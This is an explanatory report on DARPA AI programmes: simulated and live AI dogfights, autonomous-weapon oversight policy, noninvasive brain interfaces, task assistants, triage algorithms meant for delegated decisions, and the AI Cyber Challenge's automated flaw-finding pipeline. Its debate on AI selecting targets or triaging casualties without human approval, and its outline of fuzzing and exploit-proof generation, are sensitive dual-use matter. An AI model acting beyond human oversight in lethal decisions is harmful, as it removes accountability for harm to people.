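Before paying for flights, DARPA held a competition called the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether AI could learn to dogfight. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a simulator based on the F-16, and eight teams, ranging from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, built agents to fly in it.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how Lockheed Martin trained its agent, which came second. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and set its own throttle and control surfaces. It damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

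D = (3000 − d) / 2500

which gives 1 at 500 feet and 0.5 at 1,750 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet. If both survived for five minutes, the fight was a draw.

Lockheed used reinforcement learning, but a beginner almost never gets its opponent into the cone. If hits are the only thing that earns a reward, the agent may never receive one and so never learn. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for bad ones. This is called reward shaping. The penalty for flying too low, for example, was

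r = −4 · [1 − S(h)], where S(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20))

and h is the height in feet. The penalty is close to zero at 1,400 feet, −2 at 1,300 and almost −4 at 1,200, so the agent starts losing points well before it reaches the 1,000-foot limit.

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the APL team's account of the competition, that reward shaping can encourage unintended behaviour and limits the agent to solutions its designers already had in mind. To train its own practice opponents, APL relied on a series of gradually harder tasks combined with self-play, in which the newest version of an agent fights saved copies of earlier versions. When the newest version wins often enough, the software adds a copy of it to the group of opponents and training continues.

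Lockheed used self-play as well as shaping. Its agent had three networks with different styles. One tried to hold a position behind the opponent, and the other two went for shots with different levels of aggression. A fourth network chose among them ten times per simulated second. The agent began with easy, scripted opponents. By the end it had practised against 30 different opponents as well as itself, fighting the difficult ones more often. The individual networks took up to a month to train.

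The engineers also found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics chips, with the difference appearing around the sixth decimal place. Because the agent acted 50 times a second, these differences accumulated, and it sometimes lost a fight on one chip that it would have won on another. Lockheed solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. A real aircraft, with noisy sensors and changing weather, would introduce far larger differences.

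### The 5–0 result

The teams first fought APL's agents at two events in late 2019 and January 2020. The finals took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020, after the pandemic forced DARPA to abandon plans for an event in Las Vegas. On the first day the teams fought APL's agents again, and on the second they fought each other. The best four then competed in a knockout, and the winner faced a human pilot.

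Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the knockout and then beat the human pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot, call sign "Banger", belonged to the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one exceptional agent.

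The AI's win depended on the simulator. The agents knew exactly where both aircraft were at every moment, which no pilot does in combat. APL tried to make the contest fairer by giving the human a virtual-reality headset that displayed much the same information, but the pilot still had to interpret the display, while the agent received the numbers directly. A weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast called the Heron agent's aim "superhuman" but said the simulation was a long way from real F-16 training, according to Aviation Today (2020). The agents had not learned to follow the safety rules that pilots follow in practice fights, or to avoid manoeuvres that would damage the jet. Dan Javorsek, ACE's manager, said the AI had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment".

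### Dogfights in a real aircraft

Javorsek planned to move from simulation to small drones, then to a jet trainer and finally to an F-16, according to the slides for a 2021 talk, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*. In December 2022 ACE's developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, also called VISTA, and flew it several times over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School keeps at Edwards Air Force Base in California for experiments.

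The first dogfights between an AI-flown jet and a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023 and lasted two weeks. The X-62A flew defensively at first, to build confidence that it was safe, and then attacked. The two aircraft flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other, including in nose-to-nose passes. Some fights started with the AI at a disadvantage.

The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Both figures cover the whole series of tests, not only the dogfights with the F-16. Engineers could sometimes load new software while the jet was in the air. Two pilots in the cockpit could disconnect the AI at any time, but they never had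 to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

DARPA and the Air Force would not say how often the AI won. Ryan Hefron, then ACE's manager, told reporters that the aim had been to show that such agents could be tested safely (Defense News, *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024). That is a reasonable aim for a test programme, and the unused safety switch is good evidence that it was met. But no score from the real flights is public, only one from a simulator in which the agents had perfect information.

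The flights continued in 2024, and that May an AI-controlled jet carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed jet, according to Copp (2024) in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

### Measuring a pilot's trust

Reliability is how often the machine does what it should, whereas trust is the pilot's attitude to the machine. A pilot who trusts an unreliable system too much will miss its mistakes, and one who trusts a reliable system too little will spend effort on unnecessary checks, which can cause mistakes elsewhere.

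The trust people say they have in automation may not match how they use it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army study, separate from ACE, in which 17 military aviators did several simulated flying tasks at once. They could hand parts of the work to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general attitude to technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. The situation mattered more. For example, they were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a weak link between stated trust and use, but its results are a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone.

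In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), ACE researchers Highland, Schnell and colleagues studied nine pilots' trust in an AI agent during a series of live flights. The agent handled the dogfight while the pilot managed a wider mission. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked away from their own task to check on it, and their mental workload. In related flights at the University of Iowa, according to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated commands for the jet and a safety pilot carried them out.

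These measurements show how much a pilot trusts an agent, but not whether that trust is justified. Suppose one agent makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand fights and another does so once in ten. A pilot who glances up every ten seconds may be wasting attention on the first and taking a serious risk with the second, but the eye tracker would record the same behaviour. Highland and colleagues left this question to later work. SoarTech, which led the first phase of the trust research, also said its next step was to compare pilots' trust with the agents' actual abilities, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

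In a later experiment partly funded by ACE, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system designed to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and doing other combat tasks. With the system, pilots performed better, reported a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. But the agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated, so the experiment could not show whether the extra trust was justified. XAI's researchers had similarly found that it was easier to raise people's trust with explanations than to make that trust accurate.

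### VENOM and combat beyond visual range

There is only one X-62A, which limits how much testing DARPA can do. VENOM, a joint effort with the Air Force that began under ACE, converts ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for AI. The first three arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 2024, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA Awards BAE Systems $4 Million* (2024). Pilots began flying a converted jet in June 2026 to check the new equipment, and about a month later an AI agent took control in the air, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

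DARPA announced the flights on 16 July 2026 and said the conversion kit connects the AI to the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can flip a switch to move between human and AI control. The advance is mainly in scale, since DARPA can use several converted aircraft to test agents that fly together, which the X-62A could not do alone.

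AIR needs this because it deals with fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. DARPA asked for proposals in November 2022, and Trimble, in *DARPA Moves Autonomous Air Combat To Beyond Visual Range*, put the programme's value at $70 million. In 2025 DARPA extended STR's work through 2028 for $11.4 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (2025).

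Long-range combat is harder than AlphaDogfight, where the agent knew its opponent's position. At long range, it has only a rough idea of the position and a radar signal that might be a fighter or a decoy. Using the radar gives the agent more information but can also reveal where it is. If it fires a missile too early, the target may escape, and if it waits, the enemy may fire first. The result also comes long after the decision, which makes it harder to identify the responsible choice during reinforcement learning.

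DARPA's *AIR* divides the work into two parts. The first is to build simulations that are fast, accurate and honest about uncertainty, and that improve as they receive more data. Agents need enormous numbers of practice fights, and an agent that practises with an unrealistically good radar will learn tactics that fail with a real one. The second part is to develop agents that can coordinate several aircraft in real time while the enemy tries to deceive them. (Deliberate attacks on an AI system's inputs are the subject of two other DARPA programmes, GARD and SABER.)

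In August 2026, Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported that DARPA planned to move from single-aircraft to multi-aircraft flights over the next 12 to 24 months, and then to transfer the technology to uncrewed aircraft. James Valpiani, who had moved from the Test Pilot School to DARPA, said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in a real war.

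### Who decides to fire

The Air Force is already buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and could use this work. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* announces production contracts for two designs and a plan to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the longer term. Lockheed Martin and Shield AI, which both worked on ACE, are among six companies that can compete to supply the software. The Air Force calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous", but the term doesn't specify which decisions the software will make without a human.

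The main dispute is over whether such aircraft will select and attack targets without a person's approval. A system with a human "in the loop" cannot fire until someone agrees, while one with a human "on the loop" can act by itself as someone watches and can step in. Defense One reported in 2019 that military leaders often answered worries about "killer robots" by saying that Pentagon policy prefers a human on the loop. The policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is looser than that. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets or require a person to approve each shot.

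Critics want firmer limits on autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on those with unpredictable effects and those designed to attack people. Opponents argue that software cannot make the judgements the laws of war demand, such as whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for its mistakes. The concern about civilians applies less to a fight between military jets than to an attack on the ground, but officials have said that Collaborative Combat Aircraft could also carry out airstrikes.

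Supporters reply that flying and firing are separate jobs, so an AI can manoeuvre the aircraft while a person decides when to shoot. Kendall said in 2024 that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. But after flying in the X-62A, he also said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons.

Speed makes the two jobs hard to separate. In his slides, Javorsek listed "where the human sits on the loop" as debatable, but said it was not debatable that pilots without AI would lose to opponents who had it. If he is right, a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, and commanders will be under pressure to stop waiting. In the test flights, the person on the loop sits in the cockpit with a switch. The supervisor of an uncrewed aircraft would depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam, and might have several aircraft to watch. The directive does not specify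 how much human judgement would be "appropriate" in that situation.

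## Human-machine interfaces: brain signals, task assistants and delegated decisions

A pilot who supervises several AI-flown aircraft has to absorb information and give orders faster than a screen and a joystick allow. Three DARPA programmes have tried to ease this kind of overload in different ways. Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) aimed to connect the brain directly to a computer. Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance (PTG) aimed to give people an assistant that watches them work. In the Moment (ITM) studies when people would let an algorithm make a life-or-death decision for them.

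### N3: brain signals without surgery

Electrodes implanted in the brain already allow some patients to move a prosthetic limb and feel what it touches. The electrodes can stimulate areas less than a millimetre across with millisecond timing, but *A Multi‐Scale Computational Framework for Evaluating Wireless Neuromodulation Feasibility via Magnetoelectric Nanoparticles* lists infection and bleeding among the risks of implanting them. Few healthy people would accept those risks. DARPA's N3 programme sought a wearable device that able-bodied service members could use to control drones or defend computer networks. Al Emondi, the programme's manager, argued in DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) that future conflicts might move too fast for people using current technology, and that a better interface would keep commanders "meaningfully involved".

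The target was a portable device that could read from and write to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue (a cube about 2.5 millimetres on each side) within 50 milliseconds, according to DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*. Reading means detecting the activity of neurons, and writing means stimulating them. Existing devices that work from outside the head are much less precise. An electroencephalogram, for example, records electrical activity at the scalp, where the signals from many neurons are blended together.

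The skull is only part of the difficulty, because electrical signals also spread out as they pass through tissue, and light and ultrasound scatter, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Wearable system to sense and stimulate the brain* explains. A signal strong enough to reach the right place may therefore affect too large an area, and a faint signal coming out may be impossible to trace to its source. DARPA gave six teams four years to solve this. Krishnan Thyagarajan, who led one of the teams, called that "an aggressive timeline" in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*.

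**Magnetic particles.** The research company Battelle proposed placing tiny particles beside the neurons, without surgery, and communicating with them through magnetic fields, which pass easily through bone. Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle‐Based Wireless Brain–Computer Interface*, describe particles that work on this principle. Each has a magnetic core inside a shell that produces an electric field when something squeezes or stretches it. To stimulate a neuron:

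1. A coil outside the head applies a magnetic field, which changes the magnetisation of the core.
2. The core changes shape very slightly and strains the shell.
3. The strained shell produces an electric field.
4. That field alters the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane, which can make the neuron fire.

The particle has to touch the membrane, because charged atoms in the surrounding fluid cancel its field within about a nanometre. They also cancel the contribution of the particle's far side, so the field across the membrane is

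E = αH / 2

where H is the strength of the magnetic field and α measures how well the particle converts it. With the typical values that Zhang and colleagues use, α = 10 volts per centimetre per oersted and H = 1,000 oersteds, E is 5,000 volts per centimetre. A resting neuron has about 140,000 volts per centimetre across its membrane, so one particle changes the field by less than 4%. Many particles have to act together.

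Evidence for the approach comes from rodent experiments in the wider field. In one that Zhang and colleagues describe, rat neurons in a dish barely fired at 1,000 oersteds, fired in a burst at 1,400 and fired far more at 1,700. Neurons without particles did not respond even to the strongest field. *Wireless agents for brain recording and stimulation modalities* describes an experiment in which researchers injected particles deep into the brains of mice and changed how the animals walked by switching on a magnetic field. Injecting particles into the brain is not really nonsurgical, but Nguyen, Vriesman and colleagues (2020), in *4009 Magneto-electric nanoparticles (MENs)*, put them into the bloodstream of mice and drew them to the surface of the brain with a strong magnet.

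Reading is much further behind. In principle the process would run in reverse. A firing neuron would strain the shell, which would alter the core's magnetism, and a sensor outside the head would detect the change. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom have worked on these particles for more than a decade, still called this "largely theoretical" in March 2026. The commonly used cobalt-based core is also toxic, so the shell has to seal it completely.

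APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, looked for a brain signal it could detect with light. Its system shines a laser on brain tissue and combines the returning light with a second beam from the same laser. The combined pattern shows how far the light has travelled. If the tissue rises by 30 nanometres, the round trip becomes 60 nanometres shorter. That is less than a twentieth of the wavelength of 1,300-nanometre infrared light, but still measurable.

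In November 2024, Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* reported that tissue moves by tens of nanometres when neurons fire. David Blodgett, who led the project, said that establishing this was the first of two challenges, and that the second was recording the movement through a person's scalp and skull. *Label-Free Functional Imaging of Vagus Nerve Stimulation-Evoked Potentials at the Cortical Surface* reports using the same method on an exposed brain, where the light did not have to pass through bone.

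The other teams mostly combined several kinds of energy. Carnegie Mellon planned to use ultrasound to guide light into and out of the brain, and the Palo Alto Research Center planned to create small electric currents by combining ultrasound with magnetic fields. DARPA expected human trials in the last phase. It now marks N3 complete on its programme page, but the page still describes the 16-channel device as "envisioned". The published results on light and magnetic particles are scientifically useful but fall well short of a headset that can read and write brain signals through a human skull.

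### Privacy and consent

A single device that met N3's target would have revealed very little of what a soldier was thinking, because it would have covered only 16 cubic millimetres, roughly one eighty-thousandth of a human brain. But DARPA intended users to combine several devices, and even a coarse signal can reveal private information. Brain interfaces can pick up activity related to attention, for example. A commander would have good reason to want to know that a drone operator's attention was drifting, but the operator could reasonably worry about who else might see the record. A device that stimulates the brain may also affect more than the user's control of a machine, since DARPA's earlier implants relieved depression and improved memory.

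Consent is harder to secure in the military than in a hospital. A patient accepts the risks of an implant in the hope of treating an illness, whereas a healthy service member gets no medical benefit and may fear losing an assignment by refusing. DARPA brought in independent legal and ethical experts to advise on N3, and regulators helped the teams prepare for human trials. These are sensible safeguards for research, but they do not settle whether an operator could refuse the device once it was standard equipment. Emondi compared it to protective gear that troops put on for a mission and take off afterwards, but troops usually cannot refuse to wear a helmet. Some N3 designs would also be harder to remove than protective gear. Battelle's particles would stay in the brain for some time after the user took off the headset, and Rice University planned to genetically modify neurons to make them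 sensitive to magnetic fields.

### PTG: an assistant that watches people work

PTG had a more modest goal and used existing equipment. According to DARPA's *PTG*, military mechanics have to repair more types of machine, and medics perform more procedures, than they used to. The programme aimed to build an assistant that could coach them through unfamiliar work. Engadget's *DARPA wants AR goggles to help soldiers with complex tasks* lists three intended uses: battlefield medicine, equipment maintenance and helping to fly aircraft, especially helicopters.

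The user wears a microphone, a camera and an augmented-reality headset, which displays text and images over the user's view of the real world. When DARPA announced PTG in 2021, Bruce Draper, the programme manager, said the software must recognise the task from what the user is doing, have information on how to carry it out, give instructions one step at a time and warn the user about mistakes. If a mechanic reaches for the wrong bolt, the assistant has to identify the bolt, work out which step the mechanic has reached, compare the action with the instructions and warn the mechanic before the bolt goes in. An early error undermines the later stages, so an assistant that misidentifies the current step will give advice that is correct for a different step.

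DARPA's *A New Generation of AI Assistants* (2023) describes how the teams first tried their prototypes on cooking, because recipes have clear steps and mistakes hurt nobody. MIT Lincoln Laboratory then spent four weeks testing each prototype independently. Its evaluators deliberately performed the wrong step, or the right step slightly wrong, to see whether the assistant would detect the errors. They also tested the systems in difficult lighting. The evaluation focused on error recognition, and the results were mixed, with no prototype clearly the best.

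Mixed results on errors are a serious weakness in a task assistant because correct steps far outnumber mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that a repair has 40 steps, that a mechanic makes one mistake in every five repairs, and that the assistant wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. It will give about two false warnings per repair, or ten for every real mistake, and the mechanic will soon ignore the warnings. Instructions without warnings could still help a beginner, but a printed manual can provide those too.

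### In the Moment: measuring whether an algorithm decides like you

PTG deals with tasks that are assumed to have a correct method, while ITM, which DARPA announced in 2022, deals with decisions on which experts disagree. Its main test case is triage, in which a medic with too many casualties and too few supplies decides whom to treat first. The motivating examples in DARPA's call for proposals, *In The Moment*, were fully autonomous triage for a small military unit and for the commander of a combat hospital.

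The programme's central idea is that people will delegate more readily to an algorithm that shares their priorities, called key decision-maker attributes. One is "volume of life", the weight a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. A medic who scores high might treat several moderately injured patients, while one who scores low might devote all their effort to saving the most badly wounded. Another is "quality of life", the weight given to how well a patient is likely to function afterwards.

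Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how the company SoarTech and its partners measured the match. Participants answered a series of triage questions, each designed to test one attribute. The researchers turned each person's answers into a smooth curve showing how often they leaned each way, and did the same for the algorithm. They then compared the two curves using Jensen-Shannon divergence:

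JSD(P, Q) = ½·D(P‖M) + ½·D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Here, P is the person's pattern of choices, Q is the algorithm's, and M is the average of the two. D(P‖M) is the sum of p·log₂(p/m) over all possible choices, and measures how far P is from M. The divergence is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a medic chooses to save the larger group 80% of the time, an algorithm that does so 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.03 from the medic, and one that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.28.

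A single average score would have been simpler but worked badly in an early test. Alignment scores based on single numbers mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions the researchers had written to match the target perfectly. The curves spread the scores out more but need more data. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions, and their main experiments used about 12 and then 6 for each attribute.

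The software company Kitware used a large language model as a judge in an algorithm designed to follow a chosen set of priorities. The model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target score, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. If the model rates one option 0.9 for quality of life and another 0.3, an algorithm matched to a medic who scores 0.4 will choose the second. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes triage scenarios for testing such algorithms, with answers labelled, for example, as showing high or low risk aversion.

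### Do people delegate to an algorithm like themselves?

In the first proper experiment, Cohn and colleagues showed 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics a series of decisions without revealing whether a person or an AI had made them. Participants did not place significantly more trust in decision-makers whose priorities matched their own. The team then shortened the scenarios, displayed a severity score for each casualty's injuries and ran another study, in which alignment predicted trust and willingness to delegate for volume of life but not for quality of life. After the researchers changed how they scored the attributes and re-analysed the same data, alignment predicted trust and willingness to delegate for both attributes. The new scoring method may well be better, but the researchers developed it after a disappointing result, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

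Two other studies support the basic effect. For *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) recruited 263 civilians with no medical training through Reddit and an online job site. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great (p = 0.02). Leaving out explanations seemed to reduce trust, but not significantly (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI, but their estimates do not support this. If anything, leaving out explanations mattered less to people who agreed.

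The best evidence comes from the team that DARPA paid to evaluate ITM. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff, most of them recruited as combat medics. The study used four attributes, including how strongly a medic favours casualties from their own unit and how much a medic counts casualties' blame for the situation against them. Each participant rated an algorithm matched to their priorities, one matched to the opposite priorities and an ordinary baseline. Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of about 0.22. When forced to choose, participants preferred the matched algorithm to the baseline 85% of the time, the same figure Kitware gives as the target for ITM's second phase.

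A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. This can be reconciled with the 85% figure because a forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. The medics were also choosing between two algorithms, so the figure does not show that 85% would give the decision to an algorithm if they could keep it or pass it to a colleague.

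In a similar trial in October 2025, British military medics assessed a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, gives no results. Hiding the AI is good experimental practice because it isolates the effect of the decisions. But in real use medics would know, and some may be unwilling to let any machine decide who gets treated.

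### Whether resemblance is a good reason for trust

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See, concluded that people often rely on automation too much or too little. ITM has found a way to raise trust, but the earlier studies of explanations and of pilots suggest that higher trust is not always deserved. An algorithm can share a medic's priorities and still misjudge who is bleeding to death. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to trust an agent would weigh its values, its accuracy and the actions open to it. Trusting an agent with every problem would require almost perfect alignment and complete confidence in its knowledge.

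ITM's researchers can reply that they require shared values in addition to competence. If two algorithms assess injuries equally well and the remaining choice depends on values, it seems reasonable to prefer the one whose values you share. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) also describes the aim as matching the attributes of "trusted humans", who need not be the users. A young medic might do better with an algorithm modelled on an experienced surgeon who would sometimes disagree with them. But the experiments mostly tested whether people trust an algorithm that resembles them, and this test may reward an algorithm for repeating their mistakes.

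An algorithm matched to a medic may also repeat the medic's prejudices. Cohn and colleagues warn that one matched to someone who cares strongly about quality of life could give severely disabled patients a lower priority, and they want medical doctrine to set limits on personalisation. Favouring one's own unit is even more problematic, because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. In the British trial the casualties' injuries were comparable, so the preference acted as a tie-breaker, but an algorithm that had learned it could apply it more widely. Building such a preference into a machine is much harder to defend than measuring it, which is useful if only to discover that a medic has it.

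Other triage projects avoid part of the problem by leaving the decision to a person. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts battlefield casualties by severity from aerial images but keeps the final decision under human oversight. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), which came out of a separate DARPA triage contest, also proposes to support expert responders without replacing their judgement. Smith and colleagues argue that some decisions have to be made within seconds, so people could die while a system waits for approval. That risk is real, but it has to be weighed against the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when the algorithm chooses badly, since the medic whose priorities it copied may never have seen the patient.

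ITM's second phase, which began in April 2025, is meant to allow decisions to be delegated without a human supervising each one, according to Kitware. It also extends the work from triage to cyber defence, where an algorithm might have to choose between keeping a network running and shutting it down to protect its data.

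## Finding and fixing software flaws: the AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest to build software that finds security flaws in other software and repairs them without human help. DARPA calls such software a cyber reasoning system. In the final, seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in real open-source code, and patched 43. General-purpose AI models have since become very good at the same work, and many open-source maintainers now receive reports of flaws faster than they can deal with them.

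### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA had tried this before, without language models. More than 100 teams entered its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2014, and seven reached the final in August 2016, according to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each team's machine defended a set of network services while trying to prove that its rivals' services had flaws. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, as Linux Today's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* reported. It was also the first machine invited to the human hacking tournament at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, according to DARPA (2016).

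The machines worked on programs written only for the contest. In the 2015 qualifying round, each system had 24 hours to examine 131 deliberately insecure programs. The security company Trail of Bits found flaws in 65 of them and rewrote 94, according to its *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), but did not qualify.

The programs ran in DECREE, an environment that supported far fewer system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file) than ordinary Linux does. LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016) explains that this design suited contests but made DECREE less useful for general computing. A machine built for it had never had to process complicated file formats, millions of lines of source code or the various tools developers use to build programs. Mayhem's win, though impressive, was therefore weak evidence that a machine could repair a web server.

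### A contest on real code

AIxCC moved to open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Much of the internet, the power grid and the health system depends on it. DARPA ran the contest with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research. The organisers copied real projects and planted flaws in the copies. For the final, they wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that a language model could not simply reproduce the answer from its training data.

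lkmidas (2025), a competitor, recalls that the organisers first wanted to cover many programming languages. They settled on C, Java and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for the semi-final, and then dropped the kernel.

Seven of the 42 entrants won $2 million each at the semi-final in August 2024 and advanced to the final. They had to agree to publish their systems as open source afterwards, according to DARPA (2024). The top three teams in the final won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support, and each donated $50,000 in language-model credits to every finalist.

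*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the final. Its authors had access to the organisers' database and all seven systems' code. Several of them competed for Team Atlanta, which won, but organisers and members of two other teams also worked on the paper. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems received tasks for about 143 hours, during which nobody could intervene. Some tasks covered a whole project, and others covered only a recent change to the code, as when a developer wants to check a colleague's work before accepting it.

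The organisers set the points according to how much of a developer's time each kind of result would save:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability: an input that makes the program fail | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the results for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

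Points for the first three fell by up to half as the deadline approached. A system also lost part of its score on a task if too many of its submissions were wrong. The penalties that Zhang and colleagues report fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of correct submissions. At 90% accuracy the system loses almost nothing, at 50% it loses 6% and at 40% it loses 13%. This left the teams room to experiment, but a working developer would be much less forgiving of a tool that was wrong half the time.

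### Inside a cyber reasoning system

As an invented example, suppose that an image viewer sets aside memory for 100 pixels in each row of a picture, and then copies in however many pixels the file declares. A file that declares 200 will make the viewer overwrite memory that belongs to something else. It may crash, or an attacker may be able to take control of it. A cyber reasoning system would deal with the flaw roughly as follows:

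1. It builds the viewer with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop a program as soon as it does something illegal, such as writing outside its own memory. It also needs a harness, a small piece of code that feeds inputs to the part under test. AIxCC relied on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service with ready-made setups for more than 1,000 projects.
2. A fuzzer runs the viewer over and over on randomly altered pictures. When one of them reaches code that no earlier picture reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further.
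3. Static analysis examines the code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, such as a copy with no length check. Many of these warnings are false, so several teams used language models to pick out the most promising ones.
4. A language model reads the code around a suspicious line and writes a short script that generates a picture likely to reach it. Even the failed attempts are useful, because the fuzzer can start from them.
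5. If a sanitizer stops the viewer, the system has its proof. It compares the crash with earlier ones to avoid reporting the same flaw twice.
6. A language model receives the crash report, searches the code for the cause and proposes a patch. Here it might add a check that rejects any row longer than 100 pixels.
7. The system rebuilds the viewer, runs the proof again to see whether the crash has gone, and runs the project's own tests to see whether normal pictures still open. If any of this fails, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt.

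Fuzzing is decades old, so testing it alone helps show how much the language models added. Zhang and colleagues did this on the final's planted flaws under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs tended to require more strictly structured inputs, and some of the flaws made a program hang instead of crashing it.

The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in tasks that pointed to a recent change. Language models were especially useful when an input had to be compressed in a specific way or match a text pattern, because random changes almost never produce such an input. They did worse when an input had to pass through several steps of encryption, since a small error at one step ruined the rest.

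### Semi-final and final results

The published percentages are easy to misread because DARPA changed the total number of planted flaws. Its first announcement of the final results counted 70, of which teams found 77% and patched 61%. The corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) counts 63. It also says teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 flaws they patched are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. For the semi-final, the slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* list 59 challenges, and dividing by that total gives DARPA's published figures of 37% found and 25% patched.

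| | Semi-final, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total used for the percentages | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
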